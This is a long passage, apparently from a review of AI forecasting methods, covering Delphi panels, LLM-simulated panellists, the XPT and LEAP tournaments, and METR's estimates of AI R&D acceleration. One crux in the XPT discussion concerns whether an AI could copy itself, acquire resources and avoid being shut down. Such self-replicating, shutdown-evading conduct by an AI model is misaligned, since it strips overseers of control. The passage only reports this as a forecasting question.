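If no group can be trusted on its own, a facilitator can at least choose groups that are likely to make different mistakes. In the earlier example of 20 panellists whose errors had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error was 5.8 years. A mixed panel that lowered the correlation to 0.15 would reduce the standard error to 4.4 years, a much bigger improvement than adding another 180 people from the same profession.

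A panel of twenty is at the top of the range that Rowe and Wright recommend, and it has room for two or three experts from each of the eight groups, in line with Homberg's minimum.

| Group | Seats | Whom to look for | Interests to declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | 3 | Different subfields, and first degrees from at least two continents | Company grants and consulting |
| AGI researchers | 2 | Rival approaches | Start-ups, and dates they have defended in public |
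| Staff of leading AI companies | 3 | Three companies, including one outside the United States | Shares, and limits on what they may disclose |
| Economists | 3 | One each on growth, labour and the adoption of technology | Advisory work and investments |
| Neuroscientists | 2 | One who works with computer models and one who works with living brains | Brain-interface or AI ventures |
| Historians of technology | 2 | One who studies computing and one who doesn't | Books that argue for or against rapid change |
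| Safety researchers | 2 | One who expects rapid self-improvement and one who doubts it | Funders, and campaigns they have joined |
| Superforecasters | 3 | Good records on questions about technology | Bets and market positions on AI |

Across the groups, at least four panellists should have publicly doubted that superintelligence will arrive this century. Without this requirement, sceptics like Dreyfus will opt out. The facilitator will probably have to telephone them and explain that "never" is an acceptable answer.

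Two seats per group leave little margin for dropout. In the Delphi by Niederberger and colleagues, 56 of 91 participants stayed to the end. If people left independently at that rate, there would be about a 47% chance that at least one of the four two-seat groups would lose both its members. The facilitator should therefore recruit a reserve for every seat, and have the reserves answer from the first round so that they don't join late.

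Publishing panellists' interests beside their rationales can undermine anonymity, because everyone on the panel could guess who wrote one labelled "AGI researcher, founder of a start-up". The facilitator can collect declarations of interest privately, leave them off the rationales, and publish totals at the end, such as the number of panellists who own shares in an AI company.

Quotas also partly determine the answer, because each seat counts equally in the median. A facilitator who wanted an earlier date could simply give the AGI researchers more seats. The quotas should be public before anyone answers, and the report should also give the median with each group left out in turn. For a panel like Müller and Bostrom's, this would have shown that the 2040 median depended on a single group.

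## Delphi studies of AI, with human and machine panels

Facilitators have asked Delphi panels about AI for more than half a century, but hardly ever about when superintelligence will arrive. RAND's automation panel had a similar question until the organisers replaced it with the one about IQ tests, and Japan's latest national survey included a topic on general-purpose AI. In most Delphi studies devoted to AI, the questions have been about products or policies.

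### What AI specialists expected in 1973

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) polled experts in the field for *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. The four researchers, two at Lockheed and two at the Stanford Research Institute, thought machines were still far from matching the complexity of human thought. They asked the experts when certain products would reach the prototype stage and when they would go on sale, and whether the products' likely uses were possible and desirable. They did not ask when general intelligence would arrive.

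Their magazine article *Intelligent machines are on the way* (1974) describes a full Delphi procedure. The panel of 41 experts included members of the council behind the field's main international conference. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds, and after each one they saw the group's response and could revise their views. The researchers had tested the questionnaire on colleagues and Delphi specialists. They also found that interviewing experts after a round brought out comments the experts would not have written on a form.

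The article gives the panel's expected prototype dates for nine products. The outcomes below are well-known milestones and are approximate because people can disagree about what counts as a prototype.

| Product | Prototype expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification by voice, fingerprint or face | Late 1970s | Computers helped the FBI to match fingerprints by about 1980; reliable face matching came in the 2010s |
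| Factory robot that can see what it handles | About 1980 | General Motors had one in a foundry in the early 1980s |
| Machine that takes spoken orders | About 1980 | 1990s, for share prices and flight information by telephone |
| Automatic diagnostician | About 1980 | Programs advised doctors in the 1970s; US regulators first authorised one to diagnose without a doctor in 2018 |
| Game player that can learn any new game | 1980 | A DeepMind program learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules in 2017 |
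| System that monitors incoming information and draws conclusions | Early 1980s | Arguably the 2020s, with language models |
| Robot tutor close to a human teacher | Early 1980s | About 2023, with language models |
| Typewriter that takes dictation as accurately as a typist | Mid-1980s | 2016, when Microsoft reported matching professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Mid-1980s | A permanent artificial heart in 1982, driven by a machine outside the body; no permanent liver or lung |

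Three forecasts were at least partly on time, and five products arrived roughly 15 to 40 years late. The diagnostician could count as on time or late, depending on how much of the work the machine must do alone.

Four of the five late products had to handle speech or text, which the same article lists among the field's unsolved problems. Its example is a complaint about a car that ran over a toy in a driveway, in which "it" refers in turn to the accident, the toy and the driveway. A program would need a great deal of general knowledge to follow the changes. The fifth, the game player, needed a general ability to learn, and Firschein and colleagues wrote that programs aiming at great generality usually performed unacceptably badly. The obstacles were known, but the panel's dates allowed far too little time for them. The five errors are weaker evidence than five independent errors would be,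 because somebody who was too hopeful about language would have been wrong about four products at once.

The researchers had noted a tendency to overestimate what is possible soon and underestimate what is possible in the long term. They had also contacted critics of the field, one of whom compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and thinks he has solved part of the problem of getting to the moon. Three rounds of feedback did not correct the panel's optimism, perhaps because nearly all its members shared it.

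The researchers also reported that answering all three rounds took about five hours, and that some experts who disagreed with the approach answered half-heartedly because they did not think revising the questionnaire was worth the trouble. Self-ratings of expertise clustered around "moderately expert", since true experts could be modest and novices could overrate themselves. This gave the novices' answers too much weight. The researchers tried to calibrate the ratings but saw no valid way to overcome the problem.

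### Later studies with human panels

*Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used Delphi to ask how researchers should forecast AI progress. Of the 32 experts invited, mostly in economics, technology forecasting or AI forecasting, 15 answered four open questions, including which research questions and methods deserved priority. The four facilitators merged the answers, sent the panel a summary for comment, and then asked it to score each item from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. Twelve finished the scoring. The panelists scored only once, so they could discuss one another's ideas but not revise their scores.

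The panel gave high priority to checking forecasts, including partly resolved ones, to making forecasts useful for decisions, and to the quality of the measures used to track AI. It saw more promise in statistical methods than in expert judgement, though it thought judgement could usefully supplement them. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig used a statistical method in the 1995 edition of their standard AI textbook. They plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors pointed out that no comparable rating existed for general intelligence. Their panelists discussed AGI timelines as a subject for research but were not asked to predict a date.

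In 2025, Alon and colleagues published a review of 13 Delphi studies of AI from 2014 to 2024. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) found that most Delphi work on AI concerns its use in particular sectors, such as healthcare, education and manufacturing, and that very little concerns governance. Sector studies can address practical questions, such as which hospital tasks software will take over, without forecasting when superintelligence will arrive.

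The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers that Theodore Gordon co-founded, ran a real-time Delphi on how the world should govern AGI, not on when AGI would arrive.

The European study by Ojanen and colleagues was a policy Delphi. In April 2024 they invited 203 specialists in AI policy. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both, because the organisers admitted newcomers to widen the range of views. They did not send back the first-round results in full. The second questionnaire asked new questions about concrete policies, so the panellists had no earlier estimates to revise.

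Of the panelists who answered, 86% thought strong global institutions for AI governance by the end of the decade were desirable, but only 28% thought them likely. Most (81%) expected AI to develop too fast for governments over the next ten years. To the question of what would keep European regulation from becoming obsolete, 84% rated enforcement resources as important, compared with 61% for defining AI in technology-neutral terms. Four in five opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry, so that result may reflect who answered more than the views of European experts in general.

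Asked how much AI would transform society within two decades, 36% of respondents chose the strongest description. Several commented that they worried more about near- and medium-term risks than about human extinction. The study did not seek a date for AGI or superintelligence.

### Why so few panels have dated the singularity

Two rounds of questionnaires can take four or five months, and AI can change a lot in that time. A panel that gave its first answers in September 2022 would have given its second after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of the reasons given in the first round would have been out of date, and nobody could have told whether panellists had changed their answers because of one another or because of the news. Sarma and colleagues argue that even annual assessments will be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s. They want forecasters to follow several indicators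 continuously, an approach closer to quantitative finance than to traditional technology forecasting.

Faster rounds demand more of people who already have little time. The 1973 panel needed five hours, which would be a lot to ask of an engineer at a leading AI company today, and a question about superintelligence needs longer explanations than one about typewriters. A panel on European policy could replace the experts who dropped out with other specialists in the same laws, but a facilitator who loses two of the three panellists with access to unreleased systems may not find substitutes.

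Another problem is that the sponsor of a forecast for 2050 may have retired before anyone can score it, whereas a policy Delphi is useful to its sponsor as soon as it is published. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting, because forecasters need them to calibrate their methods. Adding questions about earlier steps would help, but it would mean more work for the same busy people.

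### Panels made of language models

Researchers have tried language models as Delphi panellists because the models can answer long questionnaires at any hour. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) describes a Delphi on the future of generative AI in which a single OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, filled every role.

The software created a panel of five or 15 simulated experts. It drew each one's nationality, education, type and field of experience, and specialisation at random, and put these details into the model's instructions. Another copy of the model acted as facilitator. The researchers wrote the first open questions, and each expert gave a short answer. The facilitator turned the answers into statements, which the experts rated from 1 to 5. The facilitator then used the average ratings to write the next open questions. This cycle ran five times, and the model summarised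 the discussion at the end.

The facilitator produced far more questions than the panel could use, so the software measured how similar they were in meaning. It removed near-duplicates, then repeatedly dropped the question that most resembled the rest until the set was small enough. Unlike a conventional Delphi, the procedure had no final median or test for consensus, and the simulated experts did not revise earlier answers, since each round had new questions.

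The researchers ran the study 12 times, three times for each combination of panel size and number of questions. Geopolitical tension and international collaboration came up in all 12 summaries, economic inequality in 11, and sustainability in three. The panels predicted rival technological blocs and proposed "AI embassies" where countries could negotiate shared standards. They gave no date for AGI or superintelligence, and the researchers did not test whether the predictions came true.

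A facilitator can run the same Delphi panel from the start many times with a model, but not with people, because they learn from taking part. Repeated runs let the facilitator find out how much of a result depends on chance, or on one word in a question. Simulated panellists also don't tire or drop out. The researchers argued that the bandwagon effect was negligible too, because simulated experts do not differ in force of personality. They did not test this, and a model might still shift its answers towards an average given in its instructions.

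The answers were weaker than the procedure. The experiments took place in February 2025, but the model's training data ended in October 2023, so the panel was discussing the future of a fast-moving field with information more than a year old. Its answers about one of the technologies it recommended seemed confused. They were also mostly favourable to AI and mentioned risks only in passing, though the researchers thought this was partly due to the wording of the questions.

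A Real-Time AI Delphi uses models to assist a human panel that answers online. People still supply the knowledge and hold the responsibility, while a model can help with tasks such as summarising a long discussion for a panellist who has just logged in. The facilitator should show panellists the original reasons next to any summary, because otherwise the whole panel could miss an unusual argument that the model left out.

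### How well AI systems now forecast

The best AI forecasting systems are much better than that early panel suggests. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an online forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, as AFP reported in October in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, reports a separate comparison of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals' team led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in spring 2026, but a year before that the professionals had led by 20 points.

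These results remove one objection to machine panellists, at least for questions that resolve within months. A facilitator who wants forecasts of next year's benchmark scores could reasonably ask AI systems as well as people, and could ask the AI systems again every week. The results are not evidence that AI systems can predict when superintelligence will arrive, since neither the bots nor the professionals have a track record on that question.

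A facilitator can measure AI systems' accuracy on each subject within a day by giving them hundreds of questions that resolved after their training data ended and cutting off their access to later news. The facilitator could then weight machine panellists by their accuracy, which could help with longer forecasts. Human experts would need years to build up such a record, so human panels usually have to rely on equal weights or self-ratings.

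### Copies of one model are not independent

In a panel of 15 copies of one model, every member has the same training. Telling one copy that it is a Brazilian economist and another that it is a Finnish engineer may change which facts each one mentions. But if the model has learned a mistaken idea about how quickly machines can improve themselves, every copy may repeat it.

The correlation in the formula for correlated errors is therefore probably close to one. Suppose each copy's error has a standard deviation of ten years and the correlation is 0.9. The average of 15 copies would have a standard error of about 9.5 years, only slightly below the ten years for a single copy, and adding another thousand copies would barely reduce it. Agreement among the copies, or among the 12 runs of the 2025 study, shows that the model's answers are consistent but is little evidence that they are right.

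Using models from several companies should help, but probably less than one would expect from the number of companies, since developers train on much of the same public text. A facilitator can measure the overlap in the models' errors by giving them the same resolved questions and counting how often they miss in the same direction. The correlation might be higher on questions about superintelligence, where there would be no recent news to make the models' forecasts differ.

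Giving the panellists different information may work better. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* suggests connecting them to separate sets of documents. One copy of the model could read about chip factories, another about the economics of automation and a third about the history of failed forecasts. The panellists would then have new information to share when they exchange reasons.

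### Asking AI to date its own successors

A model's date for superintelligence comes partly from human forecasts, because its training text includes surveys, books and arguments on the subject. An answer of 2047 may only repeat the combined forecast from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Combining that answer with those of panelists who have read the same survey would count the forecast several times.

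A model's training data may also contain little about the current state of AI. OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024, nine months after its training data ended, so the data could not have included any tests of that model. Facilitators can supply recent results, but their choice of results will influence the answer, just as the summary does in a human Delphi.

Companies also train their models in how to talk about AI, and they have a commercial interest in what the public believes about it. A human employee can declare shares in the company, while for a model the facilitator can at least name the developer, include rival companies' models and check whether the answers differ by developer. Asking each model the same question in several wordings would also help, since the date it gives may be no steadier than the human researchers' dates were.

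AI systems now write much of the code for their successors, so a model that forecasts the next generation is partly forecasting work that systems like it will do. But it can't draw on memories of its earlier work in the lab, as a builder does when estimating how long a house will take, unless someone includes the records in its prompt. Companies have good reasons to keep those records private.

Human and machine forecasts are already hard to separate. Language models did most of the drafting of the 2026 RAND review of AGI forecasting by Sarma and colleagues, while people directed, checked and revised the text. Panellists can also use a chatbot to help write their rationales, and if several use the same one, their answers would share some of its errors. A facilitator who wants to compare human and machine forecasts should therefore collect both sets before circulating either, and ask the human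 panellists what AI help they used.

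## AI forecasting panels that exchanged reasons, and their accuracy

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which later set up LEAP, ran the four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Experts and superforecasters estimated how likely AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers were to wipe out humanity, and could win prizes for persuasive arguments. They exchanged reasons and could revise their estimates, as in a Delphi study, though the XPT was not strictly one. The outcomes of 38 of its questions are now known.

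### How the XPT worked

Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the organisers, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Accounts that swap the two numbers must be wrong, because 88 superforecasters answered the question on AI extinction. The experts came from several fields, and about 30 specialised in AI.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the tournament's four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put them in online teams, either of superforecasters or of experts from every field. Next, they merged superforecaster teams with expert teams. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words explaining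 their reasons.

All participants answered the questions about extinction and also received a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions. The organisers spent about six months on definitions. They defined "extinction", for instance, as fewer than 5,000 people being left alive.

The private first answers, written rationales and repeated chances to revise all come from Delphi. Unlike in a Delphi, participants argued directly with one another on a website and wrote their own summaries. Each team kept a wiki page with the strongest argument for its median forecast, the reasons it found plausible for higher and lower forecasts, and the main disagreements. This removed the risk that a facilitator would slant the summary, but the most active writers may have had more influence than in a Delphi.

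Delphi panellists seldom earn anything for accuracy, but the XPT paid for both accuracy and persuasion. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments, and the winners received cash. Forecasts for years after 2030 were harder to reward, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecasts, predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and were scored on the accuracy of these predictions.

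Reciprocal scoring measures how well people predict one another's opinions. Rose Hadshar reports that the five AI experts who were best at it, a very small sample, put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Superforecasters had higher scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts together. There is some evidence that people with high reciprocal scores also make better short-term forecasts, but nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts about 2100.

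### Two groups that stayed apart

The table shows how the median forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100 changed over the tournament.

| Group | Before discussion | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Difference | 5.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Ratio | 12 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

The difference halved, but the experts' risk estimate was still eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups lowered their estimates. If they had been persuading each other, the superforecasters' estimate should have risen. Karger put little weight on the change, because teammates' forecasts were not independent and news during those months may have reassured people. Dropout also makes the change harder to interpret. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared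 with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thought this was a big problem for measuring changes of mind, but not for the final medians, since the dropouts would probably not have changed their forecasts much.

The groups were much closer on when advanced AI would arrive. The experts' median date for a system with a long list of capabilities was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave a 2% to 3% chance. An economic singularity would produce growth that fast, and the experts' estimate was about ten times the superforecasters'.

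Disagreement about when AGI will arrive does not explain much of the gap in extinction estimates either. After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

Both groups put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the experts did not exaggerate every danger. Both could use records of past asteroid impacts, but there are no records of encounters with machines more intelligent than people.

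Relying on the experts rather than the superforecasters can change a practical decision. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used the XPT forecasts of biological disaster to weigh the benefits of faster science against its dangers. Some of its conclusions depended on the choice of group. On AI, the two groups differed less in their priorities than in their probability estimates. When Hadshar's co-authors asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on preventing disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share.

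The probabilities may depend on how the question is asked. The study of college graduates that Grace and colleagues cited was a side experiment to the XPT. Its participants first gave AI a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. After seeing the known odds of eight or ten rare events, such as death by lightning, they gave a median of one in 30 million. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people picked the lowest remaining number. As of the 2024 interview, Karger's team had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters, so it was unclear how much those groups' figures depended on the way the organisers asked.

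### Why few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation for why participants seem to have learned little from one another in four months. Participants may have looked for evidence that supported what they already believed rather than weighing every argument impartially, and felt free to do so because the outcome could not embarrass them for decades. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, where their mistakes would soon be obvious. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

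This explanation fits the evidence, but so does a simpler one. Someone who thinks AI will be harmless until it passes a certain level of ability would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, even with no fear of embarrassment. The superforecasters faced the same lack of feedback, so they could dismiss the danger without risking an early correction.

Several participants blamed the format. One, commenting on the institute's announcement, had spent 90 minutes on a single forecast and recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the argument was no longer fresh. The team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and this participant never connected with any of them. Another had wanted video calls to work out why people disagreed. A third wondered whether team loyalties had made both sides more stubborn. Delphi's anonymity is meant to help people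 back down, but it may also make other participants easier to ignore.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought that 59 questions had spread the discussion too thinly. In McCluskey's account, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, one participant saw it as a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causes. McCluskey pointed them to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, and they began to think the problem might be solvable, but they probably had other doubts that the two never got to discuss. Many of the other superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, like earlier waves of excitement about AI, and McCluskey found no way to get them to look more closely.

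McCluskey also did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. Karger recalled an exchange that shows why this matters. An expert based a forecast on the figures in *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. They could get no further because the expert had given a source for the figures but not the reasoning behind them.

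The way the organisers recruited people also made agreement less likely. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members have long worried about human extinction. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so the tournament may have lost some of the strongest doubters before it started.

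The discussion also ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The organisers went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, and according to Astral Codex Ten most of them did not want to change their answers.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 to find out whether a longer discussion of one subject would work better. Eleven were sceptical about the danger from AI, and nine of those were superforecasters. The other 11 were experts who were worried about it, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by people in the effective altruism movement. The participants read background material, argued online and met on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

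At the start, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.10%. ("Existential catastrophe" included a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.) At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Little of this small change came from the discussion. Six of the worried group lowered their estimates, and three of those six said it was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

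The participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, both during the project and afterwards, so lack of time or attention is a weaker explanation for their disagreement than it was in the XPT.

The organisers also asked participants for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. A crux is useful only if its answer is uncertain and makes a difference. Suppose a worried participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030. If it happens, they will lower the risk to 6.2%, and if it does not, they will raise it to 29.7%. These figures are consistent, because

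0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

If the average had been 30%, the participant should have raised their estimate to 30% immediately. They can expect the crux to change their estimate, but not in a particular direction.

The two groups' best shared crux was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics thought such a finding had about a 1% chance of happening, and if it did, they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the worried group's figure. Many sceptics said they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

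The groups had almost the same expectations about AGI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

That 405-year gap is the most useful result for planning a Delphi on the singularity. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and some thought a long tail of tasks would still need people. The worried group argued that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been disastrous for others. A panel that spent its rounds on the date of AGI could reach agreement without discussing these assumptions. The sample exaggerates the size of the disagreement, because the organisers chose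 people whose views were far apart, but it shows what such people disagree about.

For both sides, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. This complicates any poll that shows participants the group's numbers. Following peers is reasonable if they changed their minds because they learned something, but if each person is waiting for the others to move first, a few changes could set off many more, or a lack of change could keep everyone where they are.

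### Accuracy on 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved (the total is 172 rather than 59 apparently because it counts each forecast year as a separate question). *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, by the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the forecasts with the outcomes. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the outcome that occurred, so higher is better.

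| AI outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In all four cases progress was faster than both groups had thought likely, and the superforecasters were further off. They had put the odds against the olympiad result at 43 to 1, and the experts had put them at roughly 12 to 1. Four questions are a small sample, and they are not independent, since one general improvement in language models raised all four scores. Forecasts of AI training costs show a similar pattern, though. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was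 $35 million, and the experts' was about $65 million. Astral Codex Ten reports that a 2023 leak put the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI had already released, at $63 million.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate about hydrogen and less accurate about AI.

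Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But the typical participant did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. These rules suit many of the questions, which were about things that move slowly or rare events that did not happen. The medians of the participants' forecasts were more accurate than the typical participant by about one standard deviation. They may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but the evidence for this is weak, and they did not beat extending the trend.

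The accuracy gained by taking the median does not show that the discussion helped, because a one-round survey can also take a median. To measure the discussion's effect, the organisers would have to compare each participant's first and last answers on resolved questions. Karger said they did not have enough data to do this for the short-term questions, and called it a flaw of the project. Participants had so many questions to choose from that too few answered the same one at both the start and the end.

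Short-term accuracy did not show whose long-term forecasts to trust, although the organisers had also hoped it would. When they sorted participants into four groups by accuracy, the most accurate were about as worried about 2100 as the rest, and the correlations were all close to zero. The experts' better record on AI benchmarks is therefore a reason to trust them more about next year's benchmarks, but it gives little support to their estimate of a 3% chance of extinction.

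A stronger test will come in 2030, when more of the questions resolve. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### LEAP

The XPT's dropout rate led Karger and the institute to change the format for a later study of nuclear risk. They would send experts a survey, and perhaps a second one, instead of asking them to talk online for four months. LEAP, which the institute started in 2025, takes the same approach on a larger scale, with a new survey about once a month over a planned three years.

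LEAP's panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer some of the same questions. Unlike the XPT, LEAP has many participants from AI companies and regularly asks questions that resolve soon.

LEAP panellists write rationales, and the institute publishes summaries of them with the results. But panellists answer each survey alone, with no second round in which to read one another's reasons and revise their forecasts. A panellist may read the published summary before answering a similar question months later, but developments in the meantime could also change their forecast. In Delphi terms, LEAP is a series of one-round surveys, so it can show that opinions are changing but not whether other panellists' arguments changed them.

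In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI in November 2026 solved one of these problems, but the forecasting question has not yet formally resolved.

The event fell within the forecast period, so the forecast was not simply wrong. The panel expected the event to happen, but not nearly so soon. A 60% chance of it happening from 2026 to 2040 works out to about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. Experts who expected AI to keep improving would have given 2026 a lower chance than that and later years a higher one.

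The other forecast was that METR's 80%-reliability figure for software tasks would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. If the starting figure was for April, when the survey opened, the forecast amounts to a doubling about every seven months, close to the long-run trend METR published in 2025 for its 50%-reliability measure. On 8 May METR reported 3.1 hours, which would need to rise by only another tenth in almost eight months to match the forecast. Since AI agents can now often finish day-long software tasks, the median forecast was very probably too low.

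A second round would have helped here, because panellists who answered in April had not seen METR's new figure. A facilitator could have sent it to everyone and asked them to revisit their forecasts. Extra facts like this were the most effective feedback in RAND's student trials.

### Forecasts of faster AI research

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute studied a question closer to the singularity in a 2025 pilot, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. They asked a small group of experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to reach three times its earlier rate by 2029, for instance because AI systems had taken over much of the research. The median expert said about 20%, and the median superforecaster about 8%.

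In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

METR estimated a twofold speedup, not a threefold one, and its estimate covers one company and one type of task. But three years remain before the pilot's deadline, and METR's baseline is a more recent period than the pilot's participants could have used. If progress was already speeding up by then, the increase over the earlier rate is more than twofold. The superforecasters' 8% now looks too low. The experts' 20% may also be too low, but a doubling at one company is not enough evidence to conclude that.

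The assessment also shows how confidentiality limits the exchange of reasons. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. As a result, panellists outside the company can read METR's conclusion but cannot check it.

### Whether the misses share a direction

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but also fell short. Todd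 expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the best models had reached 94% by September.

As in the XPT, experts' forecasts were closer to the outcomes than superforecasters' were. This is the opposite of what one would expect if experts' main fault were enthusiasm for their own subject, as in the German and Austrian Delphis that Tichy studied. Company leaders fit that pattern, but they were only slightly too optimistic. They could see their own companies' plans and could act to make their forecasts come true.

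Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated what AI can do on a computer. This pattern does not hold for all technology. The XPT's forecasters expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture, RAND's panels expected too much of fusion and space travel, and AI researchers predicted too early a date for automating laundry. It is also not safe to assume the pattern will continue. A forecaster who has underestimated progress for three years might add a large correction just as progress slows, and some of the listed misses attract attention because they were surprising.

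Taking the median does not cancel out errors that run in the same direction. Nearly all the panellists underestimated progress on the olympiad question, so only new information, or a panellist who already expected faster progress and could explain why, could have corrected the median.

In the XPT, superforecasters still gave lower probabilities than the experts on all four AI outcomes after months of sharing teams with them. Had the superforecasters moved halfway towards the experts, their average probability for those outcomes would have been about 17% instead of 9.7%. But the same shift would have made their forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture worse. At the time, nobody on a team could be sure which forecasts would improve by moving towards the experts.

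Comparing the XPT with surveys that had no discussion gives no sign that sharing reasons corrected the tendency to underestimate AI progress. In Grace and colleagues' one-round survey, also held in summer 2022, AI researchers likewise expected AI to need years to master tasks that ChatGPT could do months later. LEAP's panellists, who do not discuss their forecasts, have also underestimated progress. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough.

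LEAP could run a proper test of whether exchanging reasons makes forecasts more accurate. In one of its monthly surveys, the organisers could choose questions that resolve within a year, show a random half of the panel the other members' reasons, and ask everyone to answer again. The difference in accuracy between the two halves would measure what the exchange adds, at least for forecasts of the near future.
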